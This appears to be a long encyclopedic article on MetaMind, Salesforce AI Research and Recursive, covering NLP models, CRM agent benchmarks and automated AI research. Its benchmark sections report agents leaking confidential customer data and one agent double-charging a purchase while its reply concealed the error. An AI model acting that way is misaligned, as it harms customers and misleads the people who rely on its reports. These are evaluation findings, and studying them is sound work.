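# MetaMind's founders and the leadership of Salesforce AI Research

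## MetaMind and Salesforce Research under Richard Socher, 2014–2020

Richard Socher, a German-born computer scientist, co-founded the artificial-intelligence startup MetaMind in Palo Alto, California, in 2014, the year he finished his doctorate at Stanford. The business-software company Salesforce bought MetaMind in April 2016. Socher became Salesforce's chief scientist and left in July 2020. Much of his group's best-known work there was in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Caiming Xiong, who was at MetaMind before the sale, later led research at Salesforce. He and Socher are now among the founders of Recursive, a company trying to build AI that improves itself.

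As a graduate student, Socher was on Fei-Fei Li's team that built ImageNet (2009), a database of labeled pictures in more than 20,000 categories for image recognition research. For language, he developed recursive neural networks, which combine the words of a sentence into phrases, following its grammatical tree, until one list of numbers represents the whole sentence. These networks start from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent individual words, learned from text so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. In 2014, Socher, Jeffrey Pennington and Christopher Manning published GloVe, a method for learning word vectors.

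Neural networks were then an unpopular choice for language. Most NLP researchers built statistical models that relied on features, which are properties of the text picked out by hand. Socher told Potts and Yu (2022), in *Podcast episode*, an interview for a Stanford course, that fellow students spent nearly 80% of their time designing features, though their papers were almost entirely about the statistical model. Researchers around Andrew Ng at Stanford had begun to let networks learn their own features from raw pixels, but only on tiny images of a fixed size. Sentences vary in length, so Socher devised the recursive network to handle them. Two weeks later he found out that others had invented it in the 1980s and used it on toy grammars of about ten words. His early models came close to systems built on a decade of feature design but did not clearly beat them, and NLP conferences kept rejecting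 the papers. Some reviewers, he recalls, dismissed neural networks as a thing of the 1990s. Potts, who was at Stanford at the time, remembers doubting that a single set of weights could serve for an entire language.

### The startup and its sale

MetaMind started in July 2014, according to TechWeekEurope's *Salesforce Buys Deep Learning Startup MetaMind*, and ranked its own technology just behind Google's. It raised $8 million in total. Its backers included the venture-capital firm Khosla Ventures and Marc Benioff, the co-founder and chief executive of Salesforce, according to Kokalitcheva (2016) in *Salesforce Acquires A.I. Startup MetaMind*.

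MetaMind's product let customers build AI models without AI expertise. They dragged documents or images into a web browser, and MetaMind trained a model on them, analyzed its errors and returned a working system that a programmer could call with three lines of code. SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce has acquired AI deep learning startup MetaMind* (2016) describes an image-recognition platform with language applications still in development. Socher now thinks the company tried to do too much at once. Large firms wanted their own engineers to stay in charge of the model and to buy help only with the tedious parts, such as labeling data or tracking experiments. Large companies have since been built around several of those tasks.

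MetaMind built a model that detected suspected brain bleeds in head scans, but switched it off because nobody would pay for it. Hospitals sent scans from emergency rooms to a remote radiology company, each with an urgency rating. A patient with a low rating might wait half an hour, and a brain bleed can kill in less time than that. The model checked every incoming scan and moved suspected bleeds to the top of the queue. Socher told Potts and Yu that about two dozen times a week, the model flagged a scan with a low rating and a doctor confirmed that the patient needed emergency surgery. He counts these as lives saved, which assumes that each patient would otherwise have died waiting. But a radiologist still had to read every scan for other problems, so the radiology company saved no labor, and it did not see how it could charge hospitals extra for preventing deaths.

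Salesforce and MetaMind announced the sale on April 4, 2016, without disclosing the terms. Benioff had his own money in MetaMind when his firm bought it. MetaMind closed its service to free users on May 4 and to paying users on June 4. Salesforce planned to build the technology into its customer support and marketing products. Socher promised that the group would continue its research and keep publishing.

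### Answering questions with a memory

In *Ask Me Anything*, the group's best-known paper from the startup years, Kumar, Ondruska and colleagues (2015) observed that most NLP tasks can be posed as questions about a text. Translation becomes "What is the translation into French?", and judging the mood of a review becomes "What's the sentiment?" They built the dynamic memory network to answer such questions.

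It works as follows. A recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one word to the next, turns each sentence of the text into a vector, and turns the question into a vector in the same way. The memory starts out as a copy of the question. A small scoring network then compares each sentence with the question and with the memory, and gives the sentence a weight between 0 and 1. Next, a second recurrent network passes over the sentences in order, and each sentence changes the summary only as far as its weight allows:

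$$h_t = g_t\,\mathrm{GRU}(c_t, h_{t-1}) + (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1}$$

Here $c_t$ is the vector for sentence $t$, $g_t$ is its weight, $h_t$ is the summary so far, and GRU denotes the recurrent network's ordinary update. A sentence with weight 0 leaves the summary unchanged. The network uses the finished summary to update the memory, then rereads the text with the new memory. After the last pass, an answer module turns the memory into words.

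The repeated passes matter when no single sentence holds the answer. Suppose a story has several people walking from room to room, one sentence reads "John put down the football," and the question is where the football is. On the first pass only the sentence about the football has much to do with the question. That pass brings John into the memory, so on the second pass the sentences about John's whereabouts get weight too. (In the paper's own example the second pass also put some weight, wrongly, on another place John had been.)

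Kumar and colleagues tested this on bAbI, a Facebook benchmark made of 20 kinds of short artificial story. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks used to compare AI systems. The network averaged 93.6%, slightly above the 93.3% for Facebook's own Memory Networks. The number of passes made a large difference on questions that depend on three separate facts, where accuracy rose from 0% with one pass to 16.7% with two, 64.7% with three and 95.2% with five. The network also set new records for judging sentiment in film reviews and for labeling parts of speech, the latter by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

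The bAbI result relied on training data that mark which sentences matter for each answer, and Kumar and colleagues used those marks to train the weights. The following March, in *Dynamic Memory Networks for Visual and Textual Question Answering*, Xiong, Merity and Socher (2016) improved on the best published bAbI results without using the marks and extended the design to questions about images. The paper also shows that Caiming Xiong was at MetaMind before Salesforce bought it.

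### Ten tasks, one model

In 2017, Bryan McCann published *Learned in Translation* with James Bradbury, Xiong and Socher. They trained a network to translate, then reused its internal word vectors, which vary with the surrounding words, for other tasks. Socher says that ELMo, a rival system, adopted this idea but replaced translation with language modeling. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text; a capable one can then write, answer questions and follow instructions.

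McCann led the group's next attempt at a general model. He told VentureBeat, in *Salesforce develops natural language processing model that performs 10 tasks at once*, that deep-learning models are fragile, since one that translates well may be poor at summarizing. Socher made a broader point in a Stanford lecture, *The Natural Language Decathlon* (Socher, 2019), arguing that researchers had stopped designing features by hand but had started designing a new network by hand for every task.

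In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) took ten existing datasets and rewrote every example as a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the context is an English sentence and the question asks for the German. For inference, where the task is to judge whether a second sentence follows from the first, the context is the first sentence, and the question contains the second along with the three permitted answers (entailment, neutral or contradiction). Each task is scored from 0 to 100, and the ten scores are added to give the "decaScore," which has a maximum of 1,000.

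The same network handles all ten tasks, with no parts reserved for any of them. For each word of its answer it can copy from the context, copy from the question or draw on a general vocabulary, and it mixes the three possibilities:

$$p(w) = \gamma\,p_v(w) + (1-\gamma)\,[\lambda\,p_c(w) + (1-\lambda)\,p_q(w)]$$

The terms $p_v$, $p_c$ and $p_q$ are the probabilities of word $w$ under the vocabulary, the context and the question. The network learns to set new values for $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, both between 0 and 1, at every step. Its training doesn't specify which source suits which task, but it learns to copy mostly from the context when answering questions about Wikipedia, and mostly from the question when the question lists the possible answers.

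The table compares ten copies of this network, each trained on one task, with a single copy trained on all ten. McCann and colleagues raised the joint model's total score from 562.7 to 571.7 by training it on Wikipedia questions alone before adding the other tasks.

| Task | Ten separate models | One joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about Wikipedia | 75.5 | 74.3 |
| English–German translation | 25.5 | 13.7 |
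| Summarizing news | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| Inference between sentences | 72.8 | 69.2 |
| Sentiment | 88.1 | 86.4 |
| Who did what to whom | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| Extracting relations | 15.6 | 34.7 |
| Restaurant-booking dialogue | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Questions into database queries | 72.6 | 58.7 |
| Resolving pronouns | 52.4 | 48.4 |
| Sum | 586.1 | 571.7 |

McCann and colleagues give no total for the separate models, since a user would need some way to choose between them, but the scores add up to 586.1. The joint model comes within 15 points of that with a tenth of the parameters, which is an achievement. Their claim that it does nearly as well or better on each task is harder to accept, because it scored lower on seven of the ten and its translation score fell by almost half. A large gain on relation extraction offsets much of the loss on other tasks. That gain is still interesting, because the relations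 in the test never occur in the training data.

The joint model could also handle some tasks for which it had no training examples. It classified Amazon and Yelp reviews with 82.1% and 80.8% accuracy. When McCann and colleagues reworded the sentiment question to offer "happy" and "angry" instead of "positive" and "negative," accuracy dropped only a little.

### The claim to prompt engineering

Prompt engineering is the craft of wording a prompt, the text a user gives a language model to tell it which task to do. Socher traces it to *Ask Me Anything* and the Decathlon in a 2026 interview with Thought Economics, which credits him with "pioneering the concept." He says the aim was one model that keeps getting better, and that such a model needed a single format for every task, consisting of an input, a question about the input and an output.

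*Ask Me Anything* supports this less well than he suggests. Kumar and colleagues used one design for all their tasks but trained it separately on each, so a network trained to label sentiment would not have done another task if the question changed. Socher conflates the two papers when he lists part-of-speech tagging among the tasks that his group unified within one model. That task belongs to the 2015 paper and is not one of the Decathlon's ten.

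The Decathlon is much better evidence. Its single trained network did different jobs depending on a question in plain English, and the test with "happy" and "angry" is a small experiment in rewording a prompt. But McCann and colleagues acknowledge that the idea had forerunners. Two of their ten datasets, from 2015 and 2017, came from other researchers who had already recast a language task as question answering. The Decathlon model also depended on labeled examples for each of its ten tasks, up to 840,000 for relation extraction. What people now call prompt engineering relies on a model that has learned from ordinary text and can attempt tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do.

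That kind of model came from OpenAI. Its GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, argued that it would be very difficult to keep creating labeled datasets on the scale that multitask training might require. It tested how well language models trained on web text could translate, summarize and answer questions without task-specific training. Socher says that the OpenAI researchers Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever had read the Decathlon paper, drew inspiration from it and cited it in their early GPT papers. His group showed a single network taking its instructions in English across ten hard tasks, so "pioneer" seems a fair word for the group, though "inventor" would be too strong.

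Socher told Thought Economics that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected the paper. He said the reviewers, whose reviews are still public, found it overcrowded and thought it silly to try to unify the field. He takes this as a sign of how far-fetched the idea looked, which may be right, though the model's scores on individual tasks probably also hurt the paper's chances. He had complained to Potts and Yu that multitask papers are hard to publish because a reviewer who cares about one task will see only that the model falls short on it.

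### CTRL and its release

Socher's group also had an early chance to build something like GPT-2. He says that for several years before GPT-2 appeared, he and his colleague Stephen Merity had the most accurate language models by the standard measure of next-word prediction. Socher suggested making one much larger to see what it would write. Merity preferred mathematically new ideas to months of engineering, and Socher says he lacked the conviction to insist. GPT-2 then came out with what Socher calls the same idea at a far larger scale.

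In September 2019, the group published *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which presented a language model with 1.63 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The group called it the largest language model publicly released to date. They trained it for about two weeks on 140 gigabytes of text, including Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg's books, news, Amazon reviews and 45 Reddit forums.

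What set CTRL apart was its control codes. An ordinary language model learns the probability of each word given the words before it. CTRL learns that probability given the earlier words and a code $c$ as well:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

Most codes name the source of the text, so the data needed no separate labeling. Given the code "Horror" and the opening words "A knife," the model wrote a scene with a screaming woman and a weeping spider; with "Reviews," it wrote a satisfied customer's remarks about a kitchen knife. Adding a rating of 1.0 to the "Reviews" code produced complaints. Web addresses also worked as codes, even invented ones. Given a made-up CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush and Blair when the date in the address was 2007, Obama and Cameron when it was 2014, and Trump and May when it was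 2018.

The codes could also be used in reverse, to find which source a sentence most resembled. Small changes to the sentence could alter the result. The model matched "Global warming is a lie" most closely to a forum for unpopular opinions if it ended in a full stop, and to one for simple explanations if it did not. Keskar and colleagues warned that such results show which sources a sentence resembles, not whether it is true.

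CTRL is also relevant to the prompt-engineering claim. Its paper describes written prompts as only a rough guide for a model, and presents the codes as an option for people who would rather not learn which phrasings work. A year after the Decathlon, the same four researchers and Lav Varshney were trying to make steering a language model depend less on the wording of prompts, whereas users of today's chatbots steer them mostly with ordinary sentences.

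OpenAI was then releasing GPT-2 in stages, smaller versions first, out of concern about misuse, but Salesforce published the full-sized CTRL models at once. Keskar and colleagues gave openness and replication as their reasons, and cited historical evidence that researchers' self-imposed moratoriums have been inadequate for governing technologies with so many uses. They asked outside experts at the Partnership on AI to review the release beforehand, and ran a team exercise to imagine how people might abuse the model. They also published a code of conduct alongside it and set up an email address where users could report how they were using it.

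The outside review was the most substantial of these steps because it took place while Salesforce could still have changed its mind. The later steps could do little to prevent misuse. Keskar and colleagues acknowledge that the code of conduct had no legal force, and their monitoring relied heavily on users volunteering information, which someone with bad intentions is unlikely to do. Their discussion of ethics doesn't name any particular misuse that the exercise identified, so a reader cannot judge how serious the team thought the danger was. Socher, a co-author of the paper, published articles about the dangers of AI in 2018 and 2019.

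Socher left Salesforce in July 2020 to start the search company You.com. Two years later he told Potts and Yu that he had stopped concentrating on pure research because existing models already had so many unused applications that a person could do more good by applying them than by inventing new ones. He compared the moment to the decades after the discovery of electricity, when the useful work was lighting up cities.

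## Salesforce AI Research under Caiming Xiong and Silvio Savarese

Silvio Savarese became Salesforce's chief scientist in April 2021, nine months after Socher left, according to *Dr. Silvio Savarese*, a biography from Sea, an internet company on whose board he also sits. He came from Stanford, where he had tenure and worked on computer vision and robotics. Caiming Xiong had been with the group since MetaMind. According to The Org's career profile, *Caiming Xiong*, he rose from director of AI research, in charge of conversational AI and speech recognition, to vice president. Salesforce's *Caiming Xiong* lists his later title as senior vice president. Savarese set the scientific direction and long-term strategy. Xiong built the pipeline that took research into products and also contributed to strategy.

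Xiong left in early 2026, according to LabIndex, a directory of AI laboratories, and is now a co-founder of Recursive. The author list of *Salesforce Koa*, which Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) published that October, includes Savarese but not Xiong, which is consistent with his departure. As of December 2026, Savarese still leads the group. Salesforce's *A Global Voice in AI* lists three executives under him, for incubation, product management and operations.

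Salesforce also has some interest in the idea that Xiong left to pursue, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved system is better at making the next round of improvements. Salesforce's profile of Carson S. Kahn, a vice president in another part of its AI business, lists recursive self-improvement among his past responsibilities.

### From models to agents

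In its first years under Savarese, the group worked on many kinds of model. CodeGen (2022) wrote computer code, BLIP-2 (2023) linked images to language, ProGen (2023) generated proteins, and Moirai (2024) forecast how quantities such as sales change over time.

Since 2025 the group has concentrated on agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions, such as running code or querying a database, to reach a goal. Savarese told Computer Weekly that the whole company was "moving away from being obsessed with models." He divides an agent into four parts: a memory, a reasoning component, a way to act on the world by calling software functions, and a way to communicate, such as text or speech. An agent that helps a salesperson has to remember earlier conversations with a customer and their outcomes.

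Much of the work involves building simulated workplaces to train and test agents. Before releasing its telephone agent, Salesforce ran it through thousands of simulated calls with background noise, varied accents and people talking over each other. For Koa, a language model for business agents, Chen and colleagues started with an open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA and trained it with simulated customers. A smaller model simulated both the customer and the business software, and judged the result. The reward was the share of the customer's questions that Koa resolved, and it dropped to zero if Koa made the same function call twice in a row.

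### Savarese's case for consistency

Savarese argues that companies need reliable AI more than brilliant AI. He calls the obstacle "jagged intelligence," meaning that AI does hard tasks well but fails unpredictably at easier ones. Salesforce uses the phrase when it makes this argument publicly, and acknowledges that it comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher.

In Goldman (2025), in *Wanted*, Savarese uses the example of a riddle about a man who must take a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river. In the familiar version, the boat has room for only one of them at a time, and the man must not leave the wrong pair together. In Savarese's version, the boat holds all three, so one trip is enough. A ChatGPT model from 2024 still gave the familiar answer of seven crossings.

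The riddle is one of 225 questions in SIMPLE, a benchmark that the group introduced in Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise*. Models that reason step by step before answering did about 30% better than earlier ones, so the group thought that reasoning might reduce jaggedness. It also judged that models were improving faster on hard problems than on easy ones. A question counted as easy if at least 10% of high-school students could be expected to solve it, so it could still be too hard for most students, although Salesforce describes most of the questions as simpler than that.

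Savarese's proposed goal is "enterprise general intelligence," which Salesforce defines as AI for business that "excels in both capability and consistency" and works with a company's existing systems. He prefers this to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. He told Goldman that general intelligence is "a moving target" because people keep adding new tasks to it. He thinks a business can measure whether an agent solves its problems and does so every time. These are sensible measures, but Salesforce's definition doesn't include a score that would count as success, so this target could move too. CIO (2026) reported that in March 2026 Savarese called enterprise general intelligence "our true north star for 2026 and 2027."

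### CRMArena-Pro

The group's most detailed evidence that agents fall short comes from *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), which Xiong and Savarese co-authored. The researchers simulated two companies in Salesforce's customer relationship management (CRM) software, which businesses use to track customers, sales and complaints. One company sells to businesses and has 29,101 records, while the other sells to consumers and has 54,569. The records are all artificial and include emails, call transcripts, price quotes and contracts.

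The benchmark has 19 tasks, with 100 questions per task for each company. Huang and colleagues group them into four skills:

- **Workflow:** sending a complaint or a sales lead to the right employee.
- **Policy:** checking, for example, whether a price quote breaks company rules.
- **Text:** finding information in documents and conversations, such as what a customer disliked about a product.
- **Database:** calculating, for example, which employee closes sales fastest.

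In one workflow question, a customer keeps having trouble opening the online training modules for a product called VerifySim Elite, and the agent must choose an employee to handle the case. Under company policy, the case goes to the employee who has closed the most cases about the most similar issue. If employees tie, the agent compares how many cases about the product each has solved. If they are still tied, it picks the one with the fewest open cases.

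The agent therefore has to match the complaint to one of the company's 15 issue types, retrieve the closed cases of that type and count them by employee. Suppose two employees have closed three each. The agent then counts their VerifySim Elite cases and, if one employee has two and the other has one, returns the ID of the employee with two. Only the exact ID is correct, so an agent that misreads the issue will probably fail even if it counts perfectly.

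Huang and colleagues tested nine models in single-turn and multi-turn settings. In the single-turn setting, the agent received the question and any relevant policy together. In the multi-turn setting, another language model played the user and revealed the details gradually, so the agent had to ask for missing information. The table gives the average success rate across the four skills, in percent.

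| Model | Business seller, single-turn | Business seller, multi-turn | Consumer seller, single-turn | Consumer seller, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1 | 35.1 | 58.3 | 30.0 |
| o1 | 47.5 | 32.5 | 49.5 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.9 | 30.1 | 46.7 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.1 | 26.9 | 36.5 | 23.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.6 | 23.7 | 37.5 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.7 | 21.0 | 26.5 | 20.0 |
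| GPT-4o | 26.7 | 19.7 | 29.2 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.2 | 16.3 | 24.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.3 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 15.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 58.3% in single-turn work to 30.0% in conversation at one company, and from 54.1% to 35.1% at the other. The paper's headline drop, from about 58% to about 35%, combines the first company's single-turn score with the second's multi-turn score. Scores also varied widely by skill. In single-turn work, the model got 83% and 90% of the workflow questions right at the two companies, but only about 35% of the text questions.

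Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed conversations. In nine, the agent had not obtained all the information it needed, and in one the simulated user was at fault. Noticing that information is missing is a useful skill, and the test shows that these models lacked it. But a real company would normally write its routing policy into the agent's standing instructions, so the agent would not have to get it from a user. The multi-turn scores therefore probably understate what the same models could do in a well-designed system.

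### Keeping secrets

Huang and colleagues also wrote 480 questions that an agent should refuse to answer. In one, a customer asks about someone else's order. Others are requests for internal performance figures or unpublished discount rules.

With the standard instructions, which did not mention confidentiality, no model refused more than 2.9% of such requests. Even after the researchers added explicit orders to decline, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 24.2% in the single-turn setting. GPT-4o mini had the highest refusal rate, 62.9%, but it dropped to 47.9% in conversation.

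The paper presents this as a trade-off, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on ordinary customer questions fell from 38.8% to 33.1% once it had the extra instructions. The drop varied a lot between models. GPT-4o mini's single-turn score didn't fall, although it was only 8.5%. The practical lesson for companies is to restrict which records an agent can open, so that it cannot leak the others.

### Newer models

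Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) repeated the headline figures when *CRMArena-Pro* appeared in a journal, but those figures come from models dating from April 2025 or earlier. Later work shows that specialized training can greatly raise scores on this benchmark. *CRMWeaver* (2025) describes a four-billion-parameter model whose score rose from about 20% to 55.6% for the company selling to businesses and 57.1% for the one selling to consumers, roughly level with Gemini 2.5 Pro's single-turn results.

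General-purpose models have also improved quickly at the kind of conversation that agents failed at in 2025. Chen and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on Tau2Bench, an outside benchmark of simulated customer service. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, averaged 54.5%, and the newer GPT-5.5 averaged 84.0%. On the telecom questions, the score rose from 34.2% to 95.8%.

These gains count against Savarese's unenthusiastic view of progress in 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, he told Capital Brief, "We haven't seen any breakthroughs there." He may have been right about that one release, but several modest releases can add up to a large change within a year or so.

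Models score higher on Salesforce's newer benchmarks than on CRMArena-Pro, partly because the newer ones seem to be easier. On a set of 97 CRM tasks, Chen and colleagues report 91% for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 87% for Koa. GPT-4.1, which is about as old as the best models in CRMArena-Pro, scored 82%. The rise from 58% on CRMArena-Pro to 91% on the newer tasks therefore can't be used to measure progress.

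*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, October 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in which agents had to change records as well as look things up. Success rates ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%. An agent passed only if it satisfied every check on its actions and on the final state of the records, because a reply can sound polite and correct even when the agent has made a mistake. One agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice, giving the customer 310 loyalty points instead of 155, and its reply did not reveal the error.

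Some tasks explicitly barred the agent from certain actions, such as touching particular records. The systems complied in 91.2% of attempts but completed the whole task correctly in only 66.8%. Banerjee and colleagues point out that an agent may avoid a forbidden action just because it failed to act at all, so the higher figure doesn't prove good judgment.

Repeated runs provide the best support for Savarese's emphasis on consistency. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the top system, succeeded on an average of 85.5% of tasks over three runs. It completed 434 of the 555 tasks every time, which accounts for 1,302 of its 1,424 successes. The other 122 came from the 121 tasks it failed at least once. Each of those tasks could contribute at most two successes, so the model completed at least 61 of them, or just over half, in some runs but not others.

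An outside test from July 2026 also suggests that business agents still needed much improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, gave agents multi-step work in areas such as human resources and customer service and graded them on the final state of the databases. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 51%.

Savarese was right that consistency is a problem of its own, but progress in general-purpose models has helped business agents more than one would expect from his argument. Koa, which Salesforce trained specifically for this work, beat GPT-5.5 by 84.8% to 78.8% on the company's human-labeled test of function calls, but lost to it on complete CRM tasks and, by a wide margin, on Tau2Bench. Savarese's answer, in ChannelDrive's *Salesforce AI Research Unveils AI Foundry to Drive System-Level Enterprise AI*, is that the important problems for businesses "don't live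 at the model level anymore." He thinks they lie in how components work together.

### Research that supports a product

That answer suits Salesforce, which sells Agentforce, a platform for building and running agents. In *Why Generic LLM Agents Fall Short in Enterprise Environments*, Salesforce uses the CRMArena-Pro results to argue that customers need such a platform. But the CRMArena-Pro paper compares nine language models in a generic setup and does not test Agentforce. As evidence for Agentforce, Salesforce cites customer results, such as agents resolving 70% of one accounting firm's administrative chats during busy tax weeks in 2025. These figures may be accurate, but they can't show that Agentforce would have done better on the benchmark.

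The company also overstates what the paper found. It describes the agents as lacking context from company data and metadata, although Huang and colleagues gave every agent a description of the database and let it search the records. It also reports that agents failed to gather the necessary information in nearly half of test cases, but that figure comes from the 20 failed conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figure helps explain one model's failures and does not measure how often agents fail. The argument for a platform is still plausible, since fixed rules and access controls could have prevented some of the leaks in the experiment whatever the model did.

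The artificial data are a smaller concern. Huang and colleagues used them because real business records are rarely public. They asked 20 professionals, all of whom had to use Salesforce several times a day, to try sample tasks and rate the result. About two-thirds of the ratings were "realistic" or better. This is reasonable support for the setup, but it doesn't show how well scores in the simulation predict performance at a real company.

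### Superintelligence, jobs and control

Savarese has dismissed superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at most mental work, as a concern for businesses. In 2025 VentureBeat quoted him calling it a "distant, illusory future" that companies weren't waiting for. He prefers what he calls "boring breakthroughs," dependable improvements that people soon take for granted. His view is mostly about what customers should buy, and he offers little argument about how far AI could go.

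On jobs, AIM Research's *Jagged Intelligence Is What’s Wrong With Enterprise AI According to Salesforce* quotes him as saying, "It's not about replacing humans." That is harder to accept given his description of enterprise general intelligence in a post for Salesforce, where agents carry out whole workflows and deliver results without human intervention. Such an agent does work that a person would otherwise do, even if the employer then finds that person another task.

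The same tension affects oversight. Salesforce insists that humans "must stay at the helm" while advertising how many conversations its agents finish alone. Savarese told Goldman that agents were still a work in progress, and pointed to filters that let customers block specific actions. The dangers he discussed were mistakes and unreliable behavior inside a business, and filters are a reasonable defense against those.

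Savarese joined the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2026. In his Salesforce profile, he expresses a commitment to "responsible AI governance globally" but names no policy he supports. Xiong's posts for Salesforce cover technical subjects, such as models that call software functions and a trillion-token dataset of mixed text and images.

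## You.com and Recursive: from AI search to self-improving AI

Socher started You.com in 2020 with Bryan McCann, who had led the Natural Language Decathlon at Salesforce. Marc Benioff, who had bought the You.com web address in 1996, was one of the backers. The search engine opened to the public in November 2021. Socher thought people now had too much information, so You.com had a language model summarize the search results at the top of the page. Some users asked the company to make its links bluer. Others scrolled past the summaries, Socher told Thought Economics, because they were used to seeing ads in that spot on Google and assumed these were ads too.

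You.com eventually dropped the conventional results page and displayed the AI's answer prominently, but ChatGPT won the public's attention. The company found a better business in selling search for use in other AI systems, which it began in November 2023. Language models learn from text collected up to a certain date, so chatbots need to retrieve recent web pages to answer questions about current events. In September 2025 investors put $100 million into You.com at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Even so, Socher says, it never quite had the funding to build leading models of its own.

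### The founding of Recursive

Recursive launched publicly on May 13, 2026, under the name Recursive Superintelligence, with $650 million from investors who valued it at $4.65 billion. The venture firm Greycroft and GV, the venture-capital arm of Google's parent company, led the round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested. The company had no product and, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026), fewer than 30 employees.

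Socher is chief executive, and Caiming Xiong is one of his seven co-founders. Tim Rocktäschel, a professor at University College London, came from Google DeepMind. Yuandong Tian spent more than a decade at Meta, where he led work on programs that play Go. Alexey Dosovitskiy co-wrote the 2020 paper on the Vision Transformer, an influential network design for images. Josh Tobin, Tim Shi and Jeff Clune all worked previously at OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026), Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, advises the company but is not a founder.

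Reports disagree on when the company began. SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) gives 2026 as the year Socher founded it, while BusinessCloud gives 2025. According to the Financial Times' *Months-old start-up Recursive Superintelligence raises $500mn for self-teaching AI*, a filing on the British company register shows that the founders incorporated the company in London at the end of 2025. Pratty's *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* (2026) puts the incorporation four months before April 20, 2026, which points to December 2025.

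The Financial Times also reported in April that investors had valued the company at $4 billion before their new investment. Adding the final $650 million gives the $4.65 billion valuation that Recursive announced in May.

### Automating the researcher

Socher presents Recursive as the next step in a sequence that runs through his career. Neural networks replaced hand-made features, and then a single model replaced the separate networks that researchers had designed for each task. Engineers now write prompts by hand and use their intuition to improve that model. He argues that performance has jumped each time the field replaced a manual process with a learned one, and that research itself is the biggest manual process left. He jokingly calls the present method "graduate student descent," after gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by many small corrections.

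He thinks this has only just become possible, because AI systems are computer programs and AI can now write programs. In his July 1 talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) said that models had become able to handle long coding tasks only in the previous six to eight months.

The history is a good reason to try this, but research provides less feedback than the earlier steps did. A network that learns features gets a precise correction from every training example, while a researcher may wait weeks for a single experimental result and gets no score for choosing a worthwhile question. The sequence is also less orderly than it sounds, since Socher himself says people still write prompts by hand.

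Socher wants to begin with AI research and then move on to physics, chemistry and biology. He calls the eventual result a "Eureka machine," in which a swarm of agents would draw on existing knowledge, scientific measurements, simulations and a physical laboratory. You.com's current business could supply some of that existing knowledge. Socher points out that a person using a search engine gets ten links with short snippets, while an agent can read thousands of long extracts. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, Rocktäschel's related reason for automating science is the novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier," the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb it.

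The founders' preferred method is open-endedness, which means searching without a final goal. An open-ended search keeps producing things that differ from what came before and uses them as starting points for more, whereas an ordinary optimizer keeps whatever scores best against a fixed goal. The founders' model is biological evolution. Feathers probably kept animals warm long before any of them flew, so a search that rewarded only flight would have discarded feathers. A program can imitate evolution by keeping an archive of varied solutions, including mediocre ones, and branching out from any of them.

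Clune and four of Recursive's employees used this approach in the Darwin Gödel Machine, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*. In that system, a coding agent edits its own program, and an archive keeps earlier versions so that later edits can start from any of them. The underlying language model stays the same.

### The results of June 11, 2026

Recursive published its first results four weeks after its launch, in Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). They are an example of automated AI research, in which an AI system proposes, codes, runs and judges experiments meant to improve AI. Given a target, the system repeats five steps:

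1. It proposes an idea.
2. It writes the code for it.
3. It runs the experiment.
4. It checks whether the result is real.
5. It uses what it has learned to choose the next experiment.

The system runs many such lines of research in parallel, keeps useful findings from earlier experiments and combines promising branches. In one round, it might test whether changing a small language model's memory improves its predictions. It would edit the training program, train the model for five minutes and check the score. If the score improved, it would rerun the experiment to rule out luck, and other branches could then build on the change.

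The company tested the system on three public benchmarks and set a record on each.

| Benchmark | Measure | Previous record | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat autoresearch | Prediction error after five minutes of training, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Seconds of training needed to reach a set prediction error (lower is better) | 79.7 | 77.5 |
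| SOL-ExecBench | Average score of 235 programs for graphics chips, where 1.0 is the estimated limit (higher is better) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

**NanoChat autoresearch** comes from Andrej Karpathy, who set up an AI agent to improve a small language model overnight. Each experiment may train the model for five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen:

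$$\mathrm{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $B$ is the length of the text in bytes, and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigned to each piece of text given the pieces before it. The number of bits falls as the predictions improve.

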